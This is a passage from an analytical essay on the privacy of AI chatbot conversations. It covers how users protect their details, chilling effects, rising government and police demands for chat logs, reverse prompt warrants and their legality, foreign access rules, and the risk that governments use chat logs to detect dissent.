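Ten of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed left out or disguised personal details. One asked the chatbot for a story about a fictional 65-year-old woman, then discussed her own troubles through the character. The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought precautions were pointless, and several cared more about feeling better that day than about privacy.

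For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues studied 18 Americans over six months through interviews, group discussions and, for eight of them, diaries. Some used temporary chats or a service that required no account, and several preferred Claude to ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises. Participants who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or careful. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions and found that they, too, often took responsibility for protecting their own privacy.

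Most of these precautions would do little against an investigator. Leaving out a name doesn't help much when the provider has the account details and the IP address. Using Claude didn't protect Bradley Heppner, because agents found his exchanges when they searched his home. In September 2026, Anthropic itself reported a Florida woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, according to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026). Temporary chats are more useful, but only once the provider has deleted them. Disguise can backfire, because a detective may take the invented details for facts.

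### Candor based on a mistake

If most users don't expect the police to read their chats, that risk can't be suppressing much lawful thinking today. This weakens the claim that investigators are already silencing people, but it doesn't mean that users have accepted the risk. The seven people who thought HIPAA protected them had misunderstood the danger, rather than weighed it and decided to take it. Dana's lawyer would do better to argue that she didn't know what she was giving up than that fear had silenced her, because she did type the question.

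Providers could correct users' mistaken belief that their chats are confidential with an honest, prominent warning, but the warning might cause the restraint that supporters of strong protection fear. Stronger legal protection wouldn't make these users more candid at first, because they already assume they have it. It would help later, as they learned the rules and found they had no reason to stop talking.

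The effect of a warning would depend on whether people can protect themselves and still get an answer. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students office-style tasks in a simulated ChatGPT, using documents that contained personal data. In the first session, which had no warning, the students mostly ignored privacy. In the second, a panel stopped each message that contained details such as names or social security numbers and let the students remove, replace or generalize them. The students became more aware of privacy and protected more information.

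However, the secrets were not the students' own, and the panel was not about the police. Everyone also did the session without the panel before the one with it, so practice may explain some of the change. A student loses nothing by putting a fake phone number in an email. Dana could have left out her colleague's name, but not the padded claim, because she was asking about it.

News stories about court cases also warn people that their chats can be read. The interviews by Kwesi and colleagues took place in August and September 2024, before the Palisades fire and the ruling against Heppner, so they can't show whether such cases changed anyone's habits. ChatGPT's growth to more than a billion weekly users can't show this either, because someone who has decided never to mention her marriage again may still use it for recipes. Interest in privacy soon faded after the Snowden disclosures, but a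 story about an ordinary defendant's chats may stay with people longer than one about the NSA, because they can more easily imagine being in the defendant's place.

If people do hold back, unclear rules about police reports could make them hold back more. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report a user to the police, or said whether it would tell the user afterwards. Someone who can't tell whether a bitter joke might lead to a police visit may stop making such jokes, and may also stop describing the anger behind them.

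### When holding back does harm

Exposure does some good if fear that the police might read his chats stops a man from asking a chatbot how to poison his wife. But the same fear could stop a woman from asking about bleeding after a miscarriage, which could harm her health. Penney's page counts don't distinguish between such cases, though nearly everyone who reads about car bombs is harmless, so nearly all of any fall in reading is a loss.

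Fear can also discourage people from asking questions that would help them obey the law. A man who wonders whether a tax deduction is legal may claim it anyway if he is too nervous to ask. Dana's question could have been a first step toward telling her employer. A would-be attacker who is too afraid to type doesn't get the chatbot's help, but he may go on planning, and the provider has no chance to notice him.

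The people with the most to lose have reason to fear an investigation and few other places to ask, most clearly women seeking information about abortion in states that ban it. In 2022, Nebraska police used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and courts later jailed both. Most state bans punish abortion providers rather than patients, but a frightened woman may not rely on that distinction. The interviews by Kaleva and colleagues show that this fear exists, but not how many questions it has stopped people from asking.

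People who can't get professional help would also lose a great deal. About half the participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues said therapy was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One was a transgender woman in a rural area who had no friends at the time and few therapists nearby. An immigrant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues struggled to find a therapist after coming to the United States. Immigrants who fear deportation presumably have even more reason to be careful about what they type. Dana would lose less than any of them because she has a salary and a sister to call.

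### A fairer test

Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users who agree to share their conversations, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would see no added notice. The second would see an accurate notice above the message box that police can obtain chats with a warrant. The third would use a system that keeps no readable copy, with a notice in the same place explaining this. Software could count how often each group raised subjects such as illness, sex, debt and trouble with the law. All three groups would know that researchers were collecting their chats, which might make everyone more guarded, but the differences between the groups would still be informative.

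The researchers would also have to ask participants what they had wanted to type but didn't, and whether they had asked a doctor or a friend instead. If people who saw the police notice only left out names, clearer notices might be enough. If they stopped asking the AI about their health and asked nobody else, the argument for strong protection would be much harder to dismiss.

Researchers could use donated chat histories to test whether publicity matters, by comparing the same people's conversations in the months before and after a widely reported case. They should choose the date and the sensitive topics in advance, to avoid another argument like the one over whether Penney's break came in May or June. They would also need to check the histories for gaps, because the people most frightened by the news may have deleted their old chats.

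## Does the shift concentrate investigative power?

If people hold back because they fear officials will read their chats, it matters how much officials can read. Critics worry that chat logs give investigators more power and put it in fewer hands. This worry combines four claims that researchers can test separately: a few companies hold the logs, investigators can read what people wrote long ago, one query can search every user at once, and AI can read more text than any police force has the staff to read.

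The first two are true but not new. Google handles about nine in ten web searches, so search histories are probably more concentrated than AI conversations, and many people have email going back decades. Still, Dana's log shows police what she wrote before anyone suspected her, whereas a wiretap records only what a suspect says after a judge approves it. Police can also ask a provider to keep a log while they apply for a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

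AI providers are also starting to hold more than conversations. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and rights organizations. There, Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist, pointed out that an AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. Governments can obtain this material from the AI company only if the company keeps it and can link it to a user. If it does both, detectives could get material from one company that they used to have to collect from several.

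### How many demands there are

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. Governments can obtain prompts and replies through a content request, such as a search warrant. A non-content request, such as a subpoena, covers details like a name, an email address or payment records.

| Provider and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
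| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI received 794 requests in six months, according to the latest figures on its *Trust & transparency* page. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is roughly one request for every 1.5 million users, and one content request for every 8 million. Meta received 374,516 government requests in the first half of 2025, according to the data site Voronoi, but that figure covers services such as Facebook and Instagram as well as any AI conversations.

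In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content requests and 307 in response to non-content requests. (One request can cover several accounts.) In the first half of 2025, Apple, Google and Meta shared data from over 282,000 American accounts, according to a Proton study described by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Proton sells privacy products, so it benefits from alarm about surveillance, but it took its figures from the three companies' own reports.

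The numbers are small but growing quickly. Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in 18 months and nearly doubled between the last two periods in the table. ChatGPT's user base grew much more slowly, from about 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in November 2026. Some of the growth in requests is expected when police discover a new source of evidence, and it may slow.

The counts also leave out logs disclosed in other ways, including in reports that a provider makes on its own initiative. Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026, compared with the 146 content requests it received in the first half of the year. The company may now report users to the police more often than the police ask it for conversations.

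### From geofences to prompts

A new kind of police demand for data can spread quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*. Pfefferkorn writes that they grew to more than a quarter of all U.S. warrants Google received. Google eventually moved the location data onto users' phones, where it could no longer search the data for the police.

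A reverse prompt warrant uses a similar method but searches for the words of a prompt instead of a location. The first known example is the September 2025 warrant based on a prompt about Sherlock Holmes. Federal investigators in Maine were looking for the administrator of child abuse sites that had at least 300,000 users. He had also pasted part of a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump into his chat with the undercover agent. The warrant demanded the user's account details, other conversations and payment data, according to heise online's *Precedent*.

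OpenAI sent investigators a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that investigators identified the man from personal details he had told the agent, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI's data helped.

The Maine warrant sought one person. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn notes that the warrant covered the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific replies, which makes a mistaken match very unlikely. Chatbots usually word their answers differently each time, so a long reply can be nearly unique to one conversation. By contrast, a search for everyone who had googled a particular street address could find an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

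A warrant that described a topic would be much more worrying. Police could ask a company to identify everyone who had discussed getting abortion pills in Texas, or planning a protest outside an immigration office. A language model could find these conversations even if they shared no keyword, and providers already use models this way for research and safety checks. A company that can identify every user who seems to be planning an attack could probably do the same for protests.

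OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, which should rule out a search by topic. But Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this policy to a prompt that matched several users, and whether it would fight a warrant about protest, abortion or immigration status.

### Are reverse searches lawful?

A reverse warrant starts with a clue, rather than with a suspect as an ordinary warrant does. The government argued in *Chatrie* that it needed only probable cause to believe Google's database contained information that would help solve the robbery. Chatrie replied that collecting data on every phone near the bank was like a general warrant. The Supreme Court left the dispute to the appeals court, which must now decide whether each stage of the warrant had probable cause and was precise enough.

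The Fifth Circuit had already given the most restrictive answer in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a mail carrier in Mississippi. It held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer one, even though the police had no suspect in mind. Prosecutors could still use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. On this reasoning, even the Maine warrant might be invalid, since OpenAI presumably had to search everyone's conversations to find one man's.

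The ruling's reasoning goes too far, because a company that looks up one customer by name also runs a query on a database full of other people. Kerr warned after the ruling that it might shut down much more than geofence warrants. It makes more sense to ask whose information reaches the police and who decides that it should.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took that approach in her concurring opinion in *Chatrie*, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. She thought that at least the second and third stages of the warrant were invalid, because officers chose which users to examine more closely without having to justify their choices to a judge. They had first sought extra location data and account details for all 19 devices, and "narrowed the list only because Google insisted on it". This approach would favor the Maine warrant, which left officers nobody to choose between, and count against a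 topic warrant that gave them 400 names to sort through.

The two state rulings on search queries, *Seymour* and *Kurtz*, both began with reverse warrants. In *Seymour*, Denver police asked Google who had searched for a house's address before an arson attack killed five people there. In *Kurtz*, police asked who had searched for a rape victim's name or address in the week before the attack. Both warrants led police to a suspect they had not been able to identify, which shows why they want the technique. In *Seymour*, the Colorado court upheld the use of the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, and did not decide whether they needed probable cause against each user. In *Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania court took the view that searches generally aren't private, which would give users less protection, but it ruled before *Chatrie*.

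According to Pfefferkorn's summary, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize reverse searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. He also expects police to extend them to chatbots. His statutory argument has some support in the Act's wording, which refers to records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service. But that argument helps chatbot users only if the Act covers chatbots.

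People whose names come up by mistake in a reverse search have little chance to object. *Exploring the Human Rights Implications of "Reverse Searches" Across Jurisdictions* (Abdalla and Ross, 2026) reports law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy's point that most legal protections assume the police have already identified a target. If detectives asked for the names of everyone who had discussed padded overtime, Dana might never learn that they had seen her name and cleared her.

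### What AI can read

Until recently, the volume of text gave people some protection, because no police force could read everything it might collect. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, for a population of 16 million. Suppose that every East German had kept a log of 160 conversations, about the average in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, and that each conversation was 1,000 words long. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need almost 11 hours for each log, so reading them all once would take about 85,000 people a year, nearly the entire Stasi. A small language model that cost 10 cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) could read the same text for about $340,000.

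In 2014, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani suggested that courts should pay attention to falling costs like this. They compared the costs of different ways of tracking a suspect and proposed that a new technique should raise constitutional concern if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one.

Providers already use software to monitor their users on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal (Anthropic, 2026). By comparison, governments sent it 22 requests for data in the previous six months. Many of the bans presumably concerned spam, fraud or countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they don't show that the company read 11.4 million people's private thoughts.

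It is less certain what a government would learn. Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models infer facts such as location, income and sex from the posts of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people. Models can also connect anonymous writing to a name. Lermen and colleagues (2026) tried to match accounts on the forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, their method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. Removing names from a chat log therefore protects people less than it used to.

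Models are worse at judging personality. Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT models infer people's personalities from their Facebook posts, and the results correlated only weakly with the people's own questionnaire answers (about 0.29 on average). There is no good evidence that AI can tell from a log what someone intends to do, and a search for rare plans would mostly flag people who have none. A prosecutor couldn't prove a case with a list of people flagged this way, but a government that doesn't have to prove anything can tolerate many mistakes because the harm falls on others.

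### Intelligence agencies and foreign courts

Little is publicly known about intelligence agencies' requests, because US law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 requests in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic, which publishes its range after a year's delay, reported 0 to 99 for 2024. The totals at older companies are much larger. Apple, Google and Meta shared data from 3.5 million accounts with the US government over about a decade, or 6.7 million including requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026).

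Section 702 of that act, which covers foreigners abroad, may matter less for Americans' AI conversations than for their email. Agencies collect many Americans' emails under Section 702 because those Americans wrote to a foreign target. When a foreigner chats with an AI system, there is no American correspondent. This could change as people let AI agents read and answer their email, since the agents' records would also contain messages from the people they correspond with.

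European police are also gaining easier access to user data. Data requests from EU authorities to eight large online companies rose from 87,015 in 2018 to 303,289 in 2024, according to Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence rules have let a court in one member state order data directly from a provider's office or representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

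A judge must approve an order for the content of messages, and the offense must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. If Dana lived in Cologne, her case would probably qualify, because fraud in Germany carries up to five years. Authorities in the provider's country can object to some orders, but the issuing country doesn't have to notify them when both the crime and the suspect are within its own borders.

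These rules may not cover chatbots. They apply to services that let users communicate with each other, and to those for which storing data is "a defining component". A company could argue that people use a chatbot to get answers, and that the saved history is a convenience.

Agreements under the US CLOUD Act, such as the one with Britain, also let foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies. But each order must name a specific person, account, device or similar identifier. British police therefore couldn't use the agreement to ask OpenAI to identify everyone who had discussed a topic.

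### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could keep military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action against the company while the case continued.

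The dispute was about using Claude to analyze information, not about handing over users' chats. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A large collection of chat logs would be useful for the same purpose, and the government could already have the model to read them.

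The episode supports both sides. A company did refuse, and Pfefferkorn points out that downloads of Claude surged afterwards, which gives other companies a commercial reason to resist. But the refusal put the company's government business at risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Even so, it is harder for any one company to restrain a government that can choose another supplier.

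### Finding dissent before it organizes

Amodei had described the long-run fear a month earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a powerful AI that examines billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". It could list people who disagree with the government, including some who have never said so openly. He counts AI companies among the possible dangers because they have the computing power, the most capable models and daily contact with huge numbers of people.

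In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran explained why the revolutions of 1989 had surprised almost everyone, including the governments they overthrew. He argued that people who dislike a regime hide their views, so nobody knows how many others would join a protest until some people start one. On this account, an authoritarian government is weak partly because it doesn't know what its citizens think.

Chat logs could show the authorities who has private doubts about the government. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to skip a compulsory rally may have told nobody else about her doubts. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors tolerated much online criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Chat logs could let the authorities act earlier, before people who share the same doubts have found each other.

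There is some evidence that surveillance technology changes how governments use force. Xu Xu (2021) found that digital surveillance in China led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public services, perhaps because officials who can identify their opponents have less need to keep everyone else content. Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Neither study concerned AI conversations, which can record people's thinking before they do anything a street camera could capture.

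People would probably learn to say less, as they do on monitored phones, and the government would learn less from the logs. But a government can also benefit from this silence. If the teacher no longer dares to ask the AI, she may never work out what she thinks, and she won't ask how to find others who agree with her. The danger to dissent therefore doesn't depend on the AI inferring people's thoughts accurately.

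No well-documented public case shows a government searching its citizens' AI conversations for dissent, but several cases come close. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Chinese police in Xinjiang used a system that flagged people for lawful behavior, such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbors. In September 2025 a Shanghai court jailed two developers of an AI companion app for profiting from obscene material. That case was about pornography, but officials had read conversations from a sample of paying users, who were not on trial.

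OpenAI has also disclosed that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert operations against the government's critics, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned about the operations from what the user had typed. An American company could thus read the working notes of people who seemed to be helping a foreign police force, a kind of concentrated power that critics of government surveillance rarely mention.

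Democratic governments also try to identify their critics. In 2026 the Trump administration demanded that Reddit identify a user who had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When a summons failed, the government issued a grand jury subpoena, according to Ars Technica's *US demands Reddit unmask ICE critic, summons firm to grand jury* (2026). That user had posted in public, but a chatbot might also hold drafts that a critic decided not to post.

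### Reasons to doubt the danger

Some people think the danger is overstated because a few hundred content requests a year, among more than a billion users, is not mass surveillance. Most of the publicly known cases also involve serious matters such as murder, fraud, child abuse or threats.

They also argue that the law already prevents the worst uses. *Chatrie* gives users a good argument that police need a warrant for a chat log, and Justice Kagan wrote an opinion warning against giving the government "a virtual panopticon". American officials who wanted to search for dissent would have to persuade judges that disagreement was evidence of a crime, or ignore the courts. A government willing to ignore the courts would already be dangerous, though chat logs would make it more so.

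Because of encryption, police can no longer get the content of many private messages from the companies that carry them. Google also no longer has the location data that geofence warrants used to produce. If investigators lose those sources and gain a few hundred chat logs, their power may have fallen overall. But these kinds of evidence are not equivalent, because a chat log may contain doubts that the writer never shared with anyone, even an accomplice.

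Providers can also refuse requests. Abdalla and Ross report that law enforcement withdrew about half of the more than 3,000 geofence warrants that Google challenged. Having a few large companies hold the data can therefore help users, because those companies can afford lawyers that Dana can't. In its policy, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose data only through legal process consistent with international human rights norms, except in emergencies. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in 62 of 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the other requests it contested and how many failed because it had no matching data.

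On present evidence, the skeptics are right that ordinary police work draws little on AI providers, but their argument about the future is weaker. Google's refusals came after it had answered thousands of geofence warrants, and it stopped answering them only by ceasing to hold the data. AI companies have strong reasons to keep their data, and tools for searching conversations by topic already exist. The most likely danger in a democracy is that topic searches become routine, first for crimes that almost everyone wants solved and later for lesser ones. Searching for hidden dissenters would require a much larger political change.

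### What would show who is right

The most useful figures would be the number of reverse prompt warrants and the number of accounts each one returned. Google published a separate count of geofence warrants only after there were thousands of them. OpenAI's one-page reports don't separate reverse warrants from ordinary ones. If reverse prompt warrants stay rare and each identifies one person, as in Maine, the skeptics' confidence will look justified. If a typical warrant returns dozens of accounts, investigators will be using AI conversations much as they used location data.

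Providers could also publish the types of crime involved. A rising total would be less alarming if it consisted of murder and child abuse cases than if it included shoplifting, immigration offenses and protests. Providers could report how often they objected to a request and how often they won. Readers should compare growth in content requests with growth in users, because a doubling of requests means little if the number of users also doubled.

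Procurement records would help show whether agencies are using AI to read logs in bulk, which transparency reports don't cover. If the appeals court in *Chatrie* accepts that officers may choose which users to examine without returning to a judge, police will have a model for reverse prompt warrants that return long lists of users.

Governments have so far volunteered little information. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, sent freedom-of-information requests to five countries about official pressure on AI companies, and all five declined (Asare-Kyei, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, 2026). Unless legislatures require governments to publish their own counts, the public will have to rely on figures from the companies that hold the logs.
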